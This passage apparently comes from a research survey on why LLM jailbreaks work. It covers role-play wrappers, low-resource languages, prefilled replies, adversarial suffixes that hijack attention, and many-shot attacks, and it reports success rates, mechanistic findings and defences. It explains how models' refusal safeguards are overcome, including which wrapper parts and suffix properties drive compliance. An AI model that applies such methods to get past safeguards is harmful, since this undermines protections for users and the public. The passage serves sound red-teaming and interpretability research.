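Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked much more closely at role-play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They then placed both versions in four role-play wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. Each wrapper gives the model a professional persona, a scenario in which the request comes up, and closing instructions on how to answer.

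The wrappers reduced refusals on all four open models in the study. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests without the wrappers, depending on the model and test set, and the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10% when the wrappers were added.

The matched pairs make it possible to isolate the harm. Both members of a pair sit in the same wrapper, so subtracting the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones removes most of what the wrapper contributes to both. Chowdhury and colleagues computed this contrast for bare requests, calling it $r$, and for wrapped ones, calling it $\delta$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they compared the two with

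$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

which measures how much of the original contrast survives in its original direction. If the bare contrast is 10 units long and the wrapped one extends 8 units the same way, $\rho$ is 0.8. If the wrapped contrast has shrunk to 1 unit, $\rho$ is 0.1, and if it has turned to a right angle, $\rho$ is 0 however long it is.

They measured $\rho$ at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens that open the assistant's reply. These AdvBench results are averaged over the last quarter of the layers and include only requests that the model refused when they stood alone.

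| Model | At the request, refusal lost | At the start of the reply, refusal lost | At the start of the reply, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | none kept |

When role-play overcame a refusal, most of the contrast was still present at the request, but little of it remained at the start of the reply. When the model kept refusing, the contrast was about as strong at the request (0.74 to 0.83), but more of it remained at the start of the reply. The strength of the contrast at the request is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that role-play works by disguising the request. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher numbers.

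Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation", on the idea that information about harm has to travel from the request to the reply before it can cause a refusal. They don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries it. Part of the result follows from how transformers work. A token can only draw on the tokens before it, so instructions placed after the request can't alter the activations at the request, however well they work as an attack. Zhao and colleagues' measurements avoid this limitation because they take the harmfulness score at the end of the user's text, where any part of a template could have changed it. In the two Llama models, the score still mostly marked the request as harmful.

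The comparison between bare and wrapped requests has another flaw. For three models, only the bare requests came with a system message, a one-line instruction to be helpful, so the two conditions differed in more than the wrapping. Gemma had no system message in either condition because its template doesn't accept them. Its results look much like the others', which is reassuring but is evidence from only one model.

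To test whether activations at the start of the reply affect refusal, the researchers computed the difference between the bare and wrapped contrasts at that point and added it back to the activations for wrapped harmful prompts. In the best settings, this restored refusal to 100% without changing the prompt. They also did the reverse, removing the bare contrast's direction from the activations for requests with no wrapper, and the model did not refuse up to 96.8% of those requests.

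Both figures overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the best of many layers and strengths, and tested each edit on the same requests they had used to construct it, which is why they call these tests exploratory. The most effective removals also used strengths high enough to reverse the direction rather than just remove it. On Qwen3, the repair raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for the military briefing. Still, the edits show that refusal can be removed and restored at the start of the reply without changing the words of the request.

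Misperception is probably the wrong explanation for this kind of role-play. The models kept most of the distinction between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart, but that distinction had much less influence on what they wrote.

### Why other researchers found that jailbreaks look safe

He, Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *JailbreakScope*. They tested seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models and concluded that jailbreaks deceive a model's "harmfulness perception" by shifting harmful prompts towards the region of safe ones. Their earlier version, *JailbreakLens* (2024), drew the same conclusion from four models. If they are right, the misperception claim is much stronger than the role-play results suggest.

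Probes trained on the activations at a prompt's last token distinguished harmful prompts from safe ones with about 99% accuracy from the middle layers of Llama 2 7B onward. When applied to jailbreaks, the probes classified prompts from three methods as safe at every layer of that model: DeepInception, which nests one fictional scene inside another; ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and sets it inside a task such as filling in a table; and CodeChameleon, which presents the request as code to complete. They classified prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, two methods that refine their prompts automatically, as safe in the early layers and harmful by the last ones.

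The probes may have learned to detect refusal rather than harm. The harmful prompts in their training data were ones that a model would normally refuse, and the safe prompts were ones that it would answer, so a probe could score well by detecting either harm or refusal. To interpret the probes' directions, He and colleagues identified the words that those directions make more likely. For two of the three kinds of probe, these were "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. Such words open replies, which suggests that the probes were detecting whether the model was about to answer. Zhao and colleagues had made the same objection to earlier studies of this sort, arguing that jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts near the end of the input only because the model accepts both.

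The results mostly don't conflict. Chowdhury and colleagues found a weak contrast at the start of the reply, and He and colleagues found a shift towards the safe region at the last token. Both could be measuring a weakening of refusal. A simple check would be to run the probes on harmless prompts that the model refuses by mistake. If the probes label those harmful, they are detecting refusal. Until someone does this, nested fictions like DeepInception could still hide the harm, since the role-play wrappers in the other study were much plainer.

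*JailbreakScope* also traces which components push towards refusing or complying. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head contributes most to words like "sorry" on harmful prompts, and another contributes most to agreeable openings on safe ones. Taking each head's normal activity as 1, DeepInception cut the refusal head to 0.10 and raised the agreement head to 1.00. PAIR raised the agreement head to 0.98 but left the refusal head at full strength. The paper's claim that every attack suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement is therefore too broad. Some attacks seem to work mainly by making an agreeable opening more likely, while the push to refuse remains.

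Across the five models, prompts that scored as safer on the probes also shifted these heads more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This is weaker support than it appears, because He and colleagues picked the heads by their effect on the words that the probes' directions had produced, which built in some agreement. They also measured each head's contribution without changing it.

They observed that in some successful jailbreaks the model opens with a refusal and then answers anyway, which is hard to explain as simple misperception however the probes are interpreted. In an AutoDAN example on Llama 2, the refusal head was strongly active during the first few words and then became inactive, so the model had evidently detected something to refuse. A jailbreaker can see the refusal and the answer that follows without access to the activations, and this should make them doubt that the model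 was fooled from the start.

### Unfamiliar languages and dictated openings

Misperception should be most plausible when the model barely understands the language of the request. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested this on three open models, using 385 harmful requests and matched harmless ones in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data, such as English, Spanish and Chinese. In languages with less training data, the average was over 70%, and in Yoruba it was 100%.

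The researchers trained a probe to detect harm in each language and scored it by how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were at least 0.85 for most languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu they fell towards chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models fail in two ways. In the languages with the least training data, the representation of harm breaks down. In the middle group, the harm is still readable but doesn't push the activation far enough along the refusal direction.

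Only the failure in the lowest-resource languages is misperception, and the evidence for that is incomplete. The study counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so a model that misunderstood a Yoruba request and wrote something irrelevant would count as jailbroken. In the middle group, a probe trained separately on Swahili can find information that the model doesn't use. Both failures fit Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, which did not specify which one would occur.

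Changing the script can matter as much as changing the language. Korean requests written in Latin letters got past Llama 99% of the time, although Korean is fairly well represented in training data. Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the model's representation of harm. If they are right, a jailbreaker who says that odd spelling stops the model from recognizing what a request is about would be nearly right.

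Dictating the form of the answer seems to work differently. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied attacks that tell the model how to begin its reply. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba, which passes information between tokens without using attention. They trained a probe for harm, and put some of its harmful and harmless training prompts inside jailbreak templates so that it couldn't rely on recognising a template. Whenever the probe flagged a prompt, they added the refusal direction while the model wrote its reply, which cut the attacks' success rate from 98% to 5%.

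The model ran as usual on any prompt the probe missed, so the probe must have flagged most of the attacks, which means the harm was still detectable in them. That agrees with Wei and colleagues' explanation, in which the attacks don't need to disguise anything. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that the probe's direction detected harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it. The direction given by the simple difference between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts did control refusal.

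### How much the role contributes

A model could represent the harm and still comply because of the instructions that come with a character, rather than the character itself, so evidence against misperception isn't necessarily evidence for the role claim. Yu and colleagues' experiments on jailbreak prompts didn't settle which was responsible. Chowdhury and colleagues came closer to separating the two by testing all eight combinations of the persona, scenario and closing instructions in their wrappers, this time without varying the system message. The table averages the results for three models over both test sets and all four wrappers.

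| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona had very little effect alone, but adding it to the scenario raised harmful answers by 31 points. Its effect was smaller when the scenario and closing instructions were both already in place.

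With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7, and adding the persona to both raised them by 12.4. Without a persona, the closing instructions increased the scenario's effect by 35.0 points. With a persona, they reduced it by 9.2 points. Each part fits Mackie's definition of a cause, but the parts seem partly able to substitute for each other, so there is no general answer to which one "really" works.

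These figures depend on a language model that judged each reply and marked 9,302 of 58,496 as uncertain. If every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would still have had positive effects, but the persona's 12.4-point effect could disappear or become negative.

If the role claim is right, a model should refuse again when someone removes the character or the fiction from its activations. Chowdhury and colleagues tried something close to this. They averaged the activations at the start of the reply with and without a given part of the wrapper, then shifted the activations for new harmful prompts towards the version without it. Shifting away from the persona in a full wrapper reduced harmful answers by 16 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the two Qwen models. In wrappers with no persona, shifting away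 from the scenario reduced them by 13 to 72 points. When the wrapper also had a persona, the same kind of edit still worked in Gemma but had no effect in Qwen3.

The scenario edit also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which weakens this result as evidence for the scenario. A likely reason is that the researchers computed the shift from harmful requests, which models refuse more often without the scenario. The difference between the two averages would then include refusal as well as the absence of a story. The edit may have worked mainly by adding a push to refuse, which needn't involve the fiction. If so, it breaks Woodward's condition that an intervention should affect the outcome only through the supposed cause.

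A more precise experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result. Chowdhury and colleagues found three attention heads in one layer that accounted for much of the scenario's effect. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56.2 points. Putting their outputs from the scenario into a prompt without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so these heads can't explain the whole effect.

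The researchers then tested whether the heads respond to the difference between acting out an activity and analysing it, which is about the most direct test of the role claim so far. They took the heads' outputs from prompts that asked the model to carry out the activity and put them into prompts that asked for analysis. If acting out the activity were what made the model comply, harmful answers should have risen, but they fell by 44 to 59 points. Swapping outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the results, so the heads were responding at least partly to the wording. Later tests of how the heads and other components depend on one another didn't reveal a pathway. Most of the requests in the final evaluation had already appeared in earlier analyses, so it is weaker confirmation than a test on new requests would have been.

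Jailbreakers are therefore right that a role-play frame can cause compliance, and the role claim explains better than the misperception claim why the model still represents the harm. But there is little support so far for the further idea that the model adopts a character whose rules replace its own. The persona was the least effective part of the wrapper when used alone, and no one has isolated an internal state that corresponds to playing it. Participant 10's vaguer remark in the 2022 interviews, that the model associates the situation with "this other set of priorities", fits the evidence better than either claim because it doesn't assume that the request is disguised or that the model adopts a character. However, the wrappers in this study all used respectable professionals. Prompts built around a character that refuses nothing might depend more on the persona, and the same experiment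 could still show that the role claim holds for them.

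## Why adversarial suffixes work

A jailbreaker who writes a role-play prompt or an argument can read it and guess what it does, but an adversarial suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, and a jailbreaker can't tell why it works by talking to the model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method of finding these suffixes. Their program searches for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Many of the resulting suffixes also work on requests, and sometimes on models, that weren't used in the search.

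Adversarial suffixes are hard to reconcile with the view that skill at jailbreaking is understanding, because a program can find them and a person can paste them in without any theory of why they work. The people who designed the search did start from an idea, which Wei and colleagues had also proposed, that a model is unlikely to refuse once its reply has begun agreeably. If that fully explained why suffixes work, the designers would have understood them before finding any.

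### One suffix in a small model

Arditi and colleagues examined what a suffix does to the refusal direction. They used one suffix that defeated refusal in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models, and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, which controlled for the effect of adding any text.

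When a harmful instruction had no suffix or a random one, the activations at the last token before the reply pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions.

To find out why adversarial suffixes work, researchers measured how much each attention head's output contributed to the refusal direction, and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction. With an adversarial suffix added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

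Arditi and colleagues caution that they studied only one model and one suffix, and that their analysis is not a comprehensive account of how suffixes work. They also didn't restore the heads' original attention to see whether the refusals came back, so the shift might have accompanied the jailbreak without causing it. In larger models, a suffix may have to weaken several directions to work. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

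### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, went well beyond a single suffix. For each of four models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts. They then tried every suffix on the 99 prompts it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination they calculated the "suffix push":

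$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle \mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}^{\text{suffix}}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the refusal direction, $\mathbf{a}^{\text{base}}$ is the activation for the prompt alone, and $\mathbf{a}^{\text{suffix}}$ is the activation with the suffix added. If the value along $\mathbf{v}$ drops from 7 to 2, the push is 5.

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed. The push predicted success better than how strongly the prompt initially activated the refusal direction or how far the suffix moved the activation in other directions. The exception was Vicuna, where the prompt's initial activation of the refusal direction mattered more. So the suppression that Arditi and colleagues saw with one suffix seems to be typical, at least in models of this size.

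These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also changed the search on Llama 3.2 1B to favour suffixes with a larger push away from refusal. At the best setting, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but when the search favoured the push too strongly, the rate fell below 1.4%. This weakly supports a causal role and suggests that pushing away from refusal is not enough to make a suffix effective.

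A suffix made for one prompt was only slightly more likely to work on another prompt with a similar meaning, and some suffixes failed on their own prompt but worked on others. The words alone are a poor way to predict where a suffix will work, because the best predictor is a quantity that does not appear in the conversation.

### How a suffix takes over the last tokens

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the attention finding causally in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each found by searching on a single harmful instruction, and tried them on 741 instructions. They call the percentage of instructions a suffix works on its universality. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest had between 20% and 60%.

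Researchers took 1,000 successful suffix attacks and blocked particular groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix. When they blocked the chat template tokens between the user's text and the reply, the attack almost always failed. Blocking other tokens, such as the opening words of the reply, stopped it only occasionally. The template tokens are also where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal.

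Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffix needs the template tokens only to produce an agreeable first word, with the rest of the answer following from that. They wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and cut off the template tokens again. With most suffixes, over 60% of the attacks still failed. Many suffixes also made a prewritten opening more effective than a meaningless row of punctuation did. A suffix therefore does more than the search was designed to achieve. The designers' idea about agreeable openings was enough to produce the attack, but it didn't include this part of the mechanism.

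In the reverse experiment, the researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instruction. They copied the attention heads' outputs at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Information passing from the suffix to the template tokens is thus necessary for nearly all of these attacks and sufficient for most.

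To measure how much of the model's attention output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score for any stretch of the prompt $T$:

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} Y_i,\; Y \right\rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

At a given layer, $Y$ is the vector that the attention heads add to the last template token, and $Y_i$ is the part that comes from token $i$. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest has 0.25. The scores for the whole prompt always add to 1. This measure is more informative than attention weights alone, because two tokens with the same weight can contribute vectors of very different sizes.

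They compared the searched-for suffixes with five other kinds of added text, on 30 harmful instructions:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant statements
- instructions about style
- demands that the reply begin with a greeting
- a hand-written attack that demands an agreeable opening

In the upper half of the layers, the suffixes found by search contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, including the hand-written attack. In successful attacks, the harmful instruction contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this "hijacking", the word Arditi and colleagues used for the shift in attention.

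Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma, the rank correlation between average dominance and universality was 0.55 at the best layer, which the researchers picked using a separate set of instructions. In Qwen2.5 1.5B it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The relationship held even when they measured dominance only on attacks that the model refused, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of compliance. But correlations of this size leave much of the variation in universality unexplained. The dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions it pushes the activations in. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that the refusal direction is important.

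### Weakening the attack

If hijacking causes these jailbreaks, reducing it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this without specifying which part of the prompt was the suffix. They ranked the user text's contributions to the template tokens by attention weight and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They tried this on 1,500 attack prompts per model. They also ran AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

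| Model | Attacks that succeed | AlpacaEval score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The starting rate is 60% in every row because the researchers built the test sets that way. The defence cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, a large effect but smaller than the factor of ten given in the paper's text. Scores on either test fell by at most about two points, which suggests that ordinary answers don't depend much on these few strong contributions. However, the suffixes came from searches on unprotected models. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for suffixes that spread their influence more evenly, and the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would work against those.

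### Does the model still represent the harm?

Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix made harmful requests look harmless along the refusal direction, which they note seems to conflict with an earlier result. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues found a direction that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in Vicuna 13B with over 90% accuracy, even when they added an adversarial suffix that got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. They concluded that the model still recognised the requests as harmful and that "other factors must account" for its compliance.

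Both can be right if the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues found that most suffix attacks weakened the refusal signal while the request still scored as harmful. On this reading, Zou, Phan and colleagues measured harm and Arditi's team measured refusal. The direction in *Representation Engineering* came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could have picked up refusal as well. But it can't have tracked refusal alone, because it still distinguished the two groups when the model was answering most requests in both.

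The conflict may also come partly from how the teams took their measurements. Classification accuracy doesn't measure how strong a signal is. If harmful requests score 10 and harmless ones score 0, a suffix could cut the harmful scores to 6 without causing a classification error. The experiments also used different models and suffixes. Zhao and colleagues' results are the best reason to think that the distinction between harm and refusal explains most of the conflict, because the team compared the two within each model.

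Two other results support the same explanation. *Representation Engineering* also describes an intervention that strengthened the harmfulness signal when the model detected harm. With the suffix present, the intervention raised Vicuna's refusals of harmful requests from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that Vicuna answered fell only from 98% to 92%. The harm was therefore still detectable, and strengthening the signal could restore refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines a related attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The four models tested answered almost every request they would otherwise have refused, but a probe still detected the harm about as well as it did in refused requests.

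Another reason misperception is a poor explanation of suffixes is that the harmful request is still there in plain words. Llama Guard 3, a separate model for detecting unsafe prompts, flagged between 97.8% and 100% of the successful suffix attacks that Zhao and colleagues gave it. A suffix also comes after the request, like the closing instructions in a role-play wrapper, so it can't change the activations at the request.

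### Were jailbreakers right about distraction?

Of jailbreakers' folk explanations, the idea that an unrelated task can distract a model most closely matches an internal mechanism. If this idea is right, attention heads should give less weight to the harmful words, and restoring that weight should restore the refusal. The evidence from suffixes very nearly fits both predictions. With a suffix present, the heads that normally promote refusal attend less to the request. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, its share of the weight went back to the rest of the prompt, and the attacks failed.

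Part of the resemblance is only verbal. "Attention" is an engineering term for a weighted average, and the researchers chose "hijacking" because it is vivid. The mechanism also doesn't quite match what people mean by distraction. In Zhao and colleagues' models, the last token of the user's text, which is the end of the suffix, still carried information about harm. A template token that attends to the suffix may therefore receive some of that information without triggering a refusal.

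A more serious problem is that the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed were describing readable prompts, not suffixes. The resemblance can count as knowledge only if their explanation is true of those prompts. A researcher could test this by taking readable attacks that add an unrelated task, measuring how much weight the relevant heads give to the request, and comparing the result with that for added text of the same length that doesn't defeat refusal. If restoring the weight then brought back the refusals, the jailbreakers' explanation would be correct.

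Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison offers a little evidence on readable text. Their hand-written attack also took a large share of the attention output, though less than the searched-for suffixes did. But that attack was an instruction to begin the response in a certain way rather than a distraction. The irrelevant statements were closer to what jailbreakers had in mind, and were far less dominant than the suffixes. Being off the subject is evidently not enough to draw attention away from a request, although these statements were only about 20 tokens long and a long, demanding task might have more effect.

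Some readable attacks may work differently. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, when the attacker wrote a weaker opening for the reply, the model refused some requests and answered others. It was more likely to refuse requests with a stronger harm signal. According to the paper, this attack overpowers refusal rather than making the model ignore the harm. The test covered only 70 prompts, and the harm signal was far from a perfect predictor of refusal. But if adding an unrelated task works the same way, the model is weighing the harm against something else, and Participant 10's remark about competing priorities would describe this better than distraction does.

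Even a true explanation could be a lucky guess. A jailbreaker who says "it got distracted" after every success with a cluttered prompt would say the same if the attention weights hadn't changed, so the remark doesn't depend on the mechanism. It would be more like knowledge if they could predict which of two equally long additions would draw the model away from the request, and if they gave up the explanation when such predictions failed. Someone who could do this reliably, even without having heard of attention heads, would have learned from conversation alone to detect something that researchers can otherwise find only by measuring activations.

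The interviews took place months before Zou and colleagues published their method, so jailbreakers can fairly claim to have had the idea first. But the idea is still only a hypothesis about why their own prompts work, because the best evidence for it comes from a different kind of attack from the one they described.

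## Why many-shot attacks work

The practical rule behind many-shot attacks came before the research. In the 2022 interviews, Participant 10 was already giving models a few examples and letting them continue. He couldn't have gone much further, because at the start of 2023 a typical model could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. Within a year the limit had reached 10 million tokens in some models, and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with hundreds of examples.

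They tested four kinds of harmful request on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, and measured how often it gave a harmful answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

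A jailbreaker who knew Participant 10's rule but stopped at eight examples would have concluded that it didn't work on this model.

### A law for the number of examples

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left-hand side is the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to a chosen harmful answer. $C$ sets how high the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is a floor that the loss can't go below, however many examples there are.

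With invented values of $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the loss is $4 \times 4^{-0.5} = 2$ with 4 examples and $4 \times 256^{-0.5} = 0.25$ with 256. A loss of $L$ corresponds to a probability of $e^{-L}$, so the probability of the harmful answer rises from about 14% to about 78%. Because the loss averages logarithms over many questions, these are typical probabilities and not quite the average ones. They are also the probabilities of one exact answer, which is close to the success rate if the answer is "yes" or "no". A long answer can be worded in many ways, and each wording is very improbable even when the model is almost certain to comply.

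When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\log(\text{loss}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

Training can therefore move the line up, by raising the intercept $\log C$, or flatten it, by reducing $\alpha$. If training doubles $C$ to 8 in the invented case, an attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to bring the loss down to 0.25. If training leaves $C$ at 4 but cuts $\alpha$ to 0.1, the attacker needs about a trillion.

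Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt had no examples, but each added example still helped the attacker about as much as before. Training the model specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples also raised the intercept without changing the slope much. Larger models had steeper slopes, so attacks on them needed fewer examples.

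A power law also described how the base model behind Claude 2.0 improved on six sets of harmless questions, including trivia and common-sense reasoning, as the prompt included more solved examples. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Anil and colleagues suggest that many-shot attacks rely on the same mechanism, which would make it hard to block the attacks without damaging a useful ability. The similar curves are only modest evidence for this, since quite different processes can produce power laws.

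The subject of the examples also matters. Examples only about discrimination didn't get Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The prompts that failed and those that worked had the same question-and-answer format, so the model was evidently doing more than repeating that format.

### Examples as evidence

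Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose that a model acts as if it were weighing hypotheses about the text it is continuing. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the assistant in the text answers everything, $c'$ the hypothesis that it refuses harmful requests, and $x$ the examples so far. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

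Suppose the odds on $c$ start at 1 to 10,000, and each example is twice as likely under $c$ as under $c'$. The odds double with every example, so they pass 1 to 1 at the fourteenth and reach about 100 to 1 at the twentieth. If safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, they still pass 1 to 1 at the twentieth example. On this account, training that changes only the starting odds (the prior) delays the attack by a few examples.

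Arora and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes more than a model's priors. They trained small models on artificial text from five sources, fine-tuned them to favour one source, then used examples in the prompt to bring back the others. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning changed the models' estimated priors a lot and their knowledge of the suppressed sources very little. DPO affected that knowledge more. The team also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but the behaviour returned with enough examples.

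These priors come from fitting a formula to the models' outputs, and other formulas fit about equally well. Across seven real models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. The Bayesian law better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but the researchers tested this only on the artificial text. They say their results are compatible with models being Bayesian learners but don't prove it.

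In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior, the two effects should add in the log odds. Steering should then shift the number of examples at which behaviour flips by a predictable amount. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They fitted a formula to some steering strengths, and its predictions for other strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

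This is better evidence than a well-fitting curve, because the researchers intervened on the activations. But agreeing with a narcissistic statement is very different from giving dangerous instructions. Their formula also gives each example less weight than the one before, whereas the simplest Bayesian account weights all examples equally. That adjustment improves the fit but doesn't explain why later examples should carry less weight.

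### Heads that copy and examples that train

An older idea involves circuits such as the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Marr" followed "David" earlier in a text, the head makes "Marr" more likely the next time "David" appears. Anil and colleagues worked out a simplified version of this for whole examples. Early layers gather each example's information at its last token, one head averages over those tokens, and later layers use the average to answer the new question. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the average stabilizes, and the gap between the attack's expected success and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is a power law.

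The paper did not test whether real models work this way. In its basic form, the simplified model gives an exponent of 1 for language models of every size, but the measured exponents were larger in larger models, so it can explain at most part of why many-shot attacks work.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that "the specific mechanism underlying MSJ [many-shot jailbreaking] remains unexplained". They proposed that the examples act like a brief period of harmful fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they tracked the activations for a fixed harmful request as the number of examples increased. With one example, the activations were among those for harmful prompts. They moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 they were among those for harmless prompts.

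To explain this, the team describe reading the examples as equivalent to a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training:

$$\text{shift} \approx -\eta \times \frac{J g_1 + J g_2 + \dots + J g_N}{N}$$

The shift is the change in the activations for the harmful request, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each $g_i$ is the change in the weights that would raise the loss on example $i$ fastest, and $J$ converts a change in the weights into a change in the activations. Earlier theoretical work showed that a prompt can have the same effect as small changes to a model's MLP weights. The derivation also assumes that these changes match a step of training on the examples, because it defines the activations after the examples as the activations after such a step. The formula divides by $N$, so it averages the $g_i$. If they all point in a similar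 direction, their average is about the same for 200 examples as for 2, and the formula doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger unless the step size also grows.

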